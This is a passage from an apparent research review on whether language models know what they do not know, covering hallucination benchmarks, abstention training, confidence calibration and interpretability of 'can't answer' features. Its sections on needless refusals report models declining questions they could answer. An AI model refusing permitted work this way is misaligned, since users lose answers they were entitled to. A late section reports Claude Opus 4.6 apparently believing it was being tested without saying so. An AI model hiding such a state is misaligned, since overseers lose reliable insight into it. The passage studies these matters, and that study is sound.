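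The most accurate models had also been poor at declining to answer on the original version of the test. When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at just over 25%. Gemini 3 Pro then became the most accurate, but its hallucination rate was 88%. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

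Models can also get nearly the same index score with quite different accuracy and hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the original version in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 43, with an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 42, with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. Astra's higher accuracy made up for its additional wrong answers.

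Anthropic's models improved mainly in the same way as Astra. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first results with an index of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%, which implies that it got about 36% of the questions right. Ten months later, Fable 5.1 got 67% right, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 73%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had got 65.4% right with a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Between the two Fable models, right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the index stayed the same.

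A model can therefore differ in how much it knows and how readily it admits ignorance. It is harder to conclude that knowledge and self-knowledge can also differ in this way, because Fable 5.1's wrong answers could come from poor monitoring (not recognizing that it doesn't know) or poor control (recognizing this but answering anyway). Experiments by Kalai and colleagues that told models the penalty for a wrong answer suggest that some models have more self-knowledge than they normally use.

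The hallucination rate also tends to penalise models for knowing more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but out of 30 questions it did not get right instead of 40, so its rate rises to 67%. This could explain part of Fable's high rate, but not why Fable gave almost five times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

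### Whether the cautious models decline the right questions

A low hallucination rate could simply reflect a general habit of declining. On the original version of the test in September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this test rises strongly with size among open models, so a model this small would know few of the answers. It could reach 1% only by declining almost every question it did not know, which would be nearly the whole test, so its low rate is not evidence of self-knowledge.

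Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, must have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. It was right on about 93% of the questions it answered. If it had declined questions at random, it would have been right about as often on those, and could have scored about 93% by answering everything. That is not believable, because no model has scored above 68% on version 1.1. The same reasoning applies to Argon, which was right on about 96% of the questions it answered.

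The argument is much weaker for Fable 5.1, which was right about 76% of the time when it answered. It declined so few questions that, even if it had picked them at random, its accuracy would have been within a few points of what it could have scored by answering everything. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well it chose which questions to decline.

Google's models also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Gemini 3 Pro had an index of 13 on the original version, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Together with its hallucination rate of 88%, that implies about 54% right answers and 41% wrong ones. Ten months later, Argon gave 50% right answers and about 8% wrong ones on the same version. The share of wrong answers fell about eight times as much as the share of right ones. If Google had only made its models more reluctant to answer,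 regardless of the question, we would expect right answers to have fallen more than wrong ones.

The two models differ in many other ways, and Argon may have known things that Gemini 3 Pro did not. Still, the change is so lopsided that Argon must have some signal that separates what it knows from what it does not. The test does not show what the signal is. It might be the obscurity of the question, which a student could judge from exam statistics, or it might be something about Argon's own memory.

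### Needless refusals

On AA-Omniscience, a model that declines a question it could have answered gets the same score as one that declines because it does not know the answer. Declining such questions lowers the model's accuracy, but the score does not show how often it declined out of excessive caution rather than ignorance.

Argon seems to have been too cautious. On the original version, it was 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older and generally much weaker model. On version 1.1, Carbon's share of right answers was 10 points higher than Argon's, while its share of wrong answers was only 2 or 3 points higher. Unless this is because Carbon knows more, Argon declined many questions that it would have answered correctly about 80% of the time, and it should have answered them given a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer.

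One way to measure needless refusals is to ask the same questions again and tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues used this method to show that Claude Opus 4.5 had been holding back right answers. The method slightly overstates the problem, because some of the additional right answers will be lucky guesses that the model was right to hold back when wrong answers carried a penalty.

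Another way is to mix answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2018, a system reads a passage and either finds the answer in it or says that there is none. About half of the test questions have no answer in the passage but are written to look as if they do. A system scores zero for declining an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one, so one that always declines gets only about half marks. However, SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system can tell what is in a passage, which is different from telling what the system itself knows.

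Ravikumar proposes that tests should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with a measure of calibration. He would also separate admissions of ignorance from safety refusals, which a developer may want even when the model can answer correctly. The two already mix to some extent in Claude's results. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of the tasks across all its tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many of these were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so a small part of Fable's score came from Opus's answers.

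### How much a wrong answer should cost

In the index, each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. Artificial Analysis argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new feature for a program. A programmer can test the code by running it, but a reader may have no easy way to check a fact. The next table shows the October results recalculated with other penalties, assuming that the models would have answered the same questions.

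| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | −88 | 16 | 29 |

Fable is the best choice when errors carry no penalty, and it stays ahead of Carbon until the penalty reaches about 0.6 points. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon is best, and both Claude models do worse than a program that declines every question. These comparisons assume that the models would not change their behaviour if told about the penalty. This is unfair to any model that would be more careful, but it is reasonable for ordinary use, where people rarely state a penalty.

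Small differences in the index mean little even with the standard penalty. Each model takes the test once, and with 3,000 questions, chance could move its index by about 3 points either way. Fable, Opus and Argon are therefore practically tied. The differences between their hallucination rates are far too large to be due to chance.

Mistakes in the test matter more for cautious models. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point, while one that declines loses nothing. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A few faulty questions can greatly inflate the hallucination rate of a model that gives very few wrong answers. This may be one reason Argon's rate fell from 15% on the original AA-Omniscience to 4% on the corrected version, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The new selection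 of questions could also have suited Argon better.

AA-Omniscience also tests only the recall of facts, and the ConfidenceBench results showed that a model can judge itself well on one kind of question and badly on another. We therefore cannot infer from Carbon's low hallucination rate that it would recognise a flawed proof or a program it could not repair.

Because the test forbids tools, a model's only alternative to answering is to decline. An assistant that can search the web might be able to find the answer instead of saying "I don't know." Artificial Analysis argues that a model still needs knowledge to search well. A programmer who asks about "MCP" probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and never correct the mistake.

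## Training models to recognise what they do not know

Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" by adding that reply to its training examples, but first they have to decide which questions should get it. The right choice depends on the model, since one may easily answer a question that another should decline.

### Training on "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, dealt with this by testing the model before training it:

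1. They asked the model each question in a training set once and compared its answer with the correct one.
2. They put the questions it got right in one group and the questions it got wrong in another.
3. They wrote out the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
4. They trained the model on these examples in the usual way.

A variant replaced the answers in the second group with phrases such as "It is not known", so that the model learned to decline. The test used LLaMA-13B, an early open model, and short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. On topics that the training had covered, the model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, which is 38% of all the questions. With ordinary training, it answered every question and got 67% right. The variant reduced wrong answers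 from 33% to 6% of all the questions, but it also reduced right answers by 28 percentage points.

Part of this loss probably comes from testing the model before training it. The original model got 42% of the test questions right, and ordinary training raised this to 67%. The "unsure" group must therefore have included many questions of a kind the model could answer after training, and the method taught it to decline them.

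The trained model declined to answer nearly all of a set of questions about things that do not exist, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. With ordinary training, the same model declined only 2% of them, even when the prompt said it could refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions without using the correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and put the half whose answers varied most in the "unsure" group. In eight of twelve comparisons, the resulting confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than those from the original method. Sorting by consistency was about as useful for training as sorting by correctness.

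Researchers still use the method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used it in experiments on models that look up documents, because it had been so widely adopted.

### Rewarding honest confidence

"Sure" and "unsure" are crude categories. To train a model to give a percentage, researchers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual score for questions with a checkable answer is plain accuracy, which rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from it:

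reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, and 0.20 if it is 100%.

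The p² term rewards the model for picking the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other ways of scoring confidence have this flaw even with the extra point. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a confident error without limit, a model whose best answer had a 20% chance of being right would lose 0.3 points on average by giving that answer and stating 20% confidence. It would lose nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

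Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack facts it needed. They compared this model with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
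| Similar questions, new reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar tests, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar tests, new reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model's results are what we would expect if it stated 100% confidence every time. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The average reply grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, replies averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was still only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

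On unfamiliar tests, the model's percentages became inaccurate. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right. But its AUROC hardly fell, so it could still rank its answers about as well as before.

This model always answers, so it never withholds a right answer. Someone else has to apply the correctness threshold to decide which answers to use.

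### Rewarding a useful refusal

"I don't know" is more helpful if the model also says what it would need to know. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to do this, using a mixture of answerable questions and questions with a flaw. One flawed question states an equation for x and asks for x² + y without saying what y is. The model first learned from about 4,600 worked examples and then from these rewards:

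| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 1 if it correctly says what is missing, otherwise 0.3 |

The model also earned a point for using the required format. A second language model judged whether it had correctly identified what was missing.

After training, the model declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly identified what was missing in 55% of them, up from less than 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 52% and 47%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, about ten points below the 67.5% reached when the same training included no unanswerable questions. The model trained with unanswerable questions also declined 20% of the answerable ones, while the version trained without them declined almost none.

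Training needs to penalise the model for declining answerable questions. When Liang and colleagues removed this penalty, the model declined 82% of the unanswerable questions but also 36% of the answerable ones.

However, these rewards teach a model to recognise faulty questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge. If a question has an answer that the model does not know, a wild guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point.

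The skill also transferred only partly. The 68% comes from questions that the researchers drew from the same collections as the worked examples. On a separate test, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose only from 30% to 40%. Showing the untrained model five examples in the prompt raised its share on the first test from 9% to 59%, so the model seems to have had much of the ability before training.

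### A cut-off with a statistical guarantee

Developers can also leave the model as it is and put a filter on its answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set the filter:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and give each answer an uncertainty score. The score could come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, for example.
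2. Choose the share s of questions that the system should answer.
3. Put the cut-off at the score that a share s of the calibration answers fall below.
4. Give the model's answer to a new question if its score is at or below the cut-off, and otherwise reply "I don't know".

The first guarantee is that the system will answer a new question with a probability of at least s, and at most 1/(n + 1) more than that. The second concerns the answers it gives:

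P(right, given that it answers) ≥ (c/n) × r / (s + 1/(n + 1))

Here c is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and r is roughly the share of those that fall below the cut-off. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the system should answer half of all questions. If 450 of the 600 right answers fall below the cut-off, the bound is just under 90%. This is close to the accuracy of the calibration answers below the cut-off, which is 450 out of 500, or 90%.

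Both guarantees apply only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means it could just as well have been one of them. A hospital that calibrated the filter on general-knowledge questions would have no guarantee for questions about drug doses. The second guarantee also uses c/n as the model's true accuracy. This estimate is correct on average over many calibration sets, but it can be too high for a single small set.

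The guarantee's usefulness depends on the uncertainty score. System B from the earlier examples cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would have to choose at random which questions to answer, and the bound would be about 60% however few it answered. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a better score, based partly on how a model's internal representation of a question changes as the model processes it. On six sets of questions, this score raised a small model's AUROC from a range of 0.53–0.71 to 0.71–0.86. With it, 75% of the answers given were right on average. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered. The developer chooses what share, and a better score means that the model would have answered fewer of them correctly.

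### Changing only the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions. They asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. They also told it that a right answer would score 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Under those rules, a model should answer when it is more than 70% sure.

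Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers made it give its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had held back. On questions mostly about obscure facts, the prompt reduced the share that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. The model held back 19% of the answers it would have got right and 64% of those it would have got wrong.

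A program that discarded the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini, but worse for the two other models in the main comparison. When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, declined all but 0.2% of the questions.

The models seem to treat the announced scores as a hint to be careful rather than using them to work out the best threshold for answering. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made GPT-5 mini decline unless it was more than 99% sure. The share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they instead raised the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40, a model maximising its score would have declined every question, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers it could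 get right.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a longer procedure, in which the model lists the facts it would need to answer a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if its average confidence is at least 90%. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, this reduced wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from 13% to 9% on average. But right answers also fell, from 87% to 79%, and the models would have correctly answered more than two thirds of the questions they declined.

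### The price of avoiding an error

The table compares the methods that make a model decline ordinary answerable questions. The third column shows the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided, and the last shows what that number would have been if the model had declined questions at random. Both columns are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Right and wrong answers, before → after | Right answers lost per error avoided | If it declined at random |
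|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning variant, familiar topics | 67% and 33% → 38% and 6% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| R-Tuning variant, unfamiliar topics | 42% and 58% → 23% and 7% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini | 45% and 52% → 36% and 20% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Şenol's self-questioning, eleven models | 87% and 13% → 79% and 9% | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The third column also gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which each method breaks even, if declining scores zero. I-CALM would be worth using if the penalty were more than about 0.3 points, but self-questioning only if it were more than 2. The difference is mostly due to the questions, since a model that is already right 87% of the time has few errors to avoid and is more likely to lose a right answer when it declines.

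Every method did two to three times better than chance, so all of these models had some information about which answers were wrong, but the table does not show what that information was.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training to see how much of what the models learned would carry over to new topics.

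For each question they calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's answers and M is the number of options. The result is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. The two quantities can come apart completely, as in these made-up cases with four options:

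| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25% each | any | 25% | 0 |

The middle row is a confident error, like N.N.'s belief that Lincoln was still President.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. These estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). The researchers then added a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity in a model's last layer into a single number, and trained the probe and some additional weights in the model to predict accuracy. On topics left out of the training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

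The models had mostly learned to predict how consistently they would answer, rather than how accurately. On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a blind guess, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

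Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it was low even when the model was consistently wrong. The held-back topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is very similar to the harder multiplications in the training set.

To check whether similarity was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency in every subject. The less an individual question resembled the training questions, the more the model's confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy.

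Models learned to track consistency early in training. Later they learned to predict their accuracy on the individual training questions almost perfectly, but outside arithmetic this ability did not carry over to new topics.

When the researchers moved the probe from the last layer to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy. The consistency result suggests that the probe was not simply reading the answer the model was about to give, which the last layer determines.

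The jump from 0.04 to 0.73 exaggerates the effect of training, because the researchers read confidence from the model's words before training and from the probe afterwards. Some of the information may already have been inside the models without being reflected in their statements. The change in method does not affect the comparison between accuracy and consistency, which uses the probe throughout. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A model that reasoned first might find a contradiction and become less confident in an answer it would otherwise have given every time.

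### Self-knowledge or a stand-in for it

Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, in which a model detects how settled its own answer is. They compare tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which the model learns from its results how well it does on particular topics. An outsider could learn the same thing, much like the student who judges her answers from exam statistics. If the criterion is access to one's own state, tracking consistency looks more like self-knowledge, even though it misses confident errors. To confirm this interpretation, researchers would need to check that a model predicts its own consistency better than it predicts another model's.

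Two of the other training experiments fit this account. In *R-Tuning*, sorting the training questions by consistency worked about as well as sorting them by correctness. Damani and colleagues found that their model's ability to rank its answers carried over to unfamiliar tests but its calibration did not, as we would expect if it had learned a general signal and a sense of how often it was right that was specific to its training questions.

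They also trained a second copy of the original model to judge the answers of the model trained with the ordinary reward. On questions similar to those in training, this outside judge was nearly as good as the model that judged itself (an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69), and in mathematics it was better (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tests, the model that judged itself did better in both cases, by 0.10 and 0.05. This suggests that first-person information matters most on unfamiliar questions. However, the two models judged different sets of answers, so the comparison is not clean.

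These trained models are all small by current standards, and a larger one might learn to catch more of its confident errors. Larger models do still make such errors, since GPT-5 often repeated its wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues asked it the SimpleQA questions twice. Şenol's procedure reduced errors in all eleven models, including the largest, but his experiment did not separate accuracy from consistency. The evidence from larger models therefore doesn't show whether training could solve the problem.

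Size alone may not be enough, because a model learns from text that contains mistakes and can absorb a false statement as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues argue that the model may be unable to distinguish such an error from knowledge. People may have a similar difficulty. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, who found in 2021 that people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

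This evidence suggests that training teaches a model to recognise when its answer is unsettled. That is real self-knowledge, and it is useful because unsettled answers are often wrong. But it is only a stand-in for knowing whether the answer is right, and it fails when a wrong answer is settled. Training the model on its own answers, marked right or wrong, can correct some of these failures, as it did in arithmetic, but apparently only on questions similar to the marked ones.

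## What happens inside a model when it answers or declines

When an assistant replies that it has no record of someone, some part of its computation must have made that reply more likely than a guess. Researchers can now search for that part directly and change it to see whether the reply changes.

### Finding a feature and testing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

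x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, each a is the strength of that pattern (usually zero), and b is a constant. Researchers call the patterns features and infer what each one represents by collecting texts in which it is active.

A feature could be active whenever a model declines without affecting the decision. To test whether it has an effect, researchers switch the feature on while the model is running by adding a multiple of its pattern to the activations, or switch it off by removing the pattern, and see whether the model replies differently. The trained confidence probes in the previous section only read information from a model, so they could not show whether the model used it.

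### The default "can't answer" signal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy with 30 million features, used it to trace which features influenced which, and tested these connections in the original model.

One example is Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku does not recognise. Without conversation formatting, Haiku simply continues the text, and it completed a sentence about his sport with the word "Pickleball". As an assistant, it replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. Features related to sport still favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

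These "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch them on, so the model tends to decline every question by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both groups, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

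Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by switching on Haiku's known-answer features during the question about Batkin. Haiku then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The simulated rat in the animal research works in a similar way. Both systems can decline just because nothing strongly prompts an answer, without any positive sign that they don't know it.

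In one test, switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an interesting effect. They infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes.

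### A familiar name and an unknown fact

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous in Karpathy's field, but he did not co-write it. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name, and this was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though it lacked the fact it was asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined the question about Karpathy as well. When they activated those features for Batson, Haiku made up an answer.

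This is one example from one model, but it suggests that we should expect confident errors about obscure facts concerning well-known people and things. It also suggests that such a mechanism would not have helped N.N., the citizen who had not heard of Lincoln's assassination, because few names were more familiar to him than the President's.

### Features for known and unknown things

The Haiku study built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one Llama model. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. Then they looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other.

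They found features that worked for all four kinds of thing. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, one feature was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and even the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Features for unknown things were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown things. When they switched on the unknown-thing feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the model so that it could not write this feature into its activations, it declined far fewer than usual. Switching on the known-thing feature reduced refusals only slightly. The other two models showed similar but weaker effects.

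The researchers had found these features in the pretrained model, which had not yet been taught to decline. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal for whether the model knows something, and later training seems to connect that signal to replies such as "I don't know". This would help explain why a few examples in a prompt were enough to make the untrained model in *Abstain-R1* decline most of the faulty questions.

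The unknown-thing feature registers gaps in the model's knowledge, but it can also help keep the model from recalling what it knows. When the model answers a question about a film, components called attention heads collect facts stored with the film's title and carry them to the point where the answer begins. When the feature was switched on, these heads attended less to the title, even if the model knew the film well.

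### Answering first and correcting later

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Haiku gives a false answer because recognising a name suppresses the signal to decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the signal is present but too weak. They examined ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several steps with one of the necessary documents missing.

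From the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, Nguyen and colleagues calculated

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means the model favours answering. The sign matched what the models then did in about 98% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

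To find the parts of a model that determine the margin, the researchers gave each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks a dial that ran from off to fully on. They proceeded as follows:

1. They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They added pressure to turn every dial up. Parts that stayed off anyway were ones that promoted declining.
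3. They went back to the settings from the first step and added pressure to turn every dial down. Parts that stayed on anyway were ones that promoted answering.

In a typical model, about 5% of the parts resisted answering. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Even when a model correctly declined, the push towards answering grew until about 80% of the way through the layers, when the resisting parts reversed it.

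Nguyen and colleagues then strengthened each group by up to three times. They also trained a small separate program to decide from the activity of both groups whether the model should answer. The table shows the two kinds of error. The program's share of false answers is calculated from its overall accuracy, assuming that half the questions were unanswerable, which fits the other published figures.

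| | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 30% | 32% |
| Answering parts strengthened | 42% | 21% |
| Declining parts strengthened | 20% | 42% |
| Separate program decides | about 25% | 13% |

Strengthening either the answering parts or the declining parts only traded one kind of error for the other. It made the models more or less willing to answer, much as changing the correctness threshold would, but no better at telling which questions to decline. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals, but strengthening the declining parts even a thousandfold left many false answers.

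When the researchers removed the declining parts, the margin still separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as before (AUROC fell by 0.03). Removing the answering parts lowered AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of other parts at random. Much of a model's information about whether it can answer therefore seems to lie in how strongly the answering parts push it to answer, which again resembles the simulated rat.

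Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these false answers are a failure of control rather than of knowledge, since the models have information that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. The separate program's results partly support this. It made the right decision 81% of the time, against 69% for the models, and a similar program that read randomly chosen parts did no better than the models. But most of the first program's gain came from preventing needless refusals. It still answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 30% for the unchanged models. For many of these questions, the signal may be missing or misleading, not just too weak.

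The two accounts also differ on whether a model starts out inclined to answer or to decline. In Haiku, declining is the default and recognition overrides it, whereas in the ten open models the push to answer builds up first and a later correction has to overcome it. Both could be right, because the models and questions are different and a signal can be on by default even if it acts late. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, so their result does not explain what went wrong in the Karpathy case, but it does show that fixing name recognition would not prevent every hallucination.

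### Familiarity or knowledge of ignorance

The features in Haiku and Gemma respond mainly to familiarity, which is different from knowledge. A person can recognise an actor's face without remembering any of the actor's films. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player as known if the model could recall two facts about the player, so a feature that separates known players from unknown ones does not indicate whether the model knows a third fact.

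An unfamiliar name is good evidence of ignorance. Someone who has never heard of Michael Batkin can conclude that she does not know what sport he plays. By the tracking criterion, a model that declines for this reason has some knowledge of its ignorance. A familiar name is less informative, because the model may know one fact about the person and not another.

Some models also have a signal that is more specific to the question. Ferrando and colleagues searched a small Gemma chat model for features whose strength just before an answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best one predicted the model's errors moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, or that someone's condition had not been disclosed. It may represent the general idea that something is unknown, which the model also applies to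 its own answers.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, likewise separates familiarity with a name from reliability about the facts, using a measure of how dispersed a model's activations are. Anyone who builds a warning system from a model's internal signals needs to know which of the two a signal measures, because a signal that measured only familiarity would miss the Karpathy error.

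### Whether a model's words report the signal

A model could use such a signal to decide whether to answer and still describe its own knowledge wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma models whether they were sure they knew a given player, film, city or song. The models were biased towards "yes" even for things they did not know. Switching on the unknown-thing feature made "yes" less likely for things they knew, and switching on the known-thing feature made "yes" more likely for things they did not know. So the models' statements depended on the signal, but not enough to be accurate.

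Larger models also leave things out of their replies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to translate activations into ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods. The result shows that a model's silence about an internal state is not evidence that the state is absent, although the state in this case was a belief about being tested rather than a judgement of the model's own knowledge.

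### Inserting a concept and asking about it

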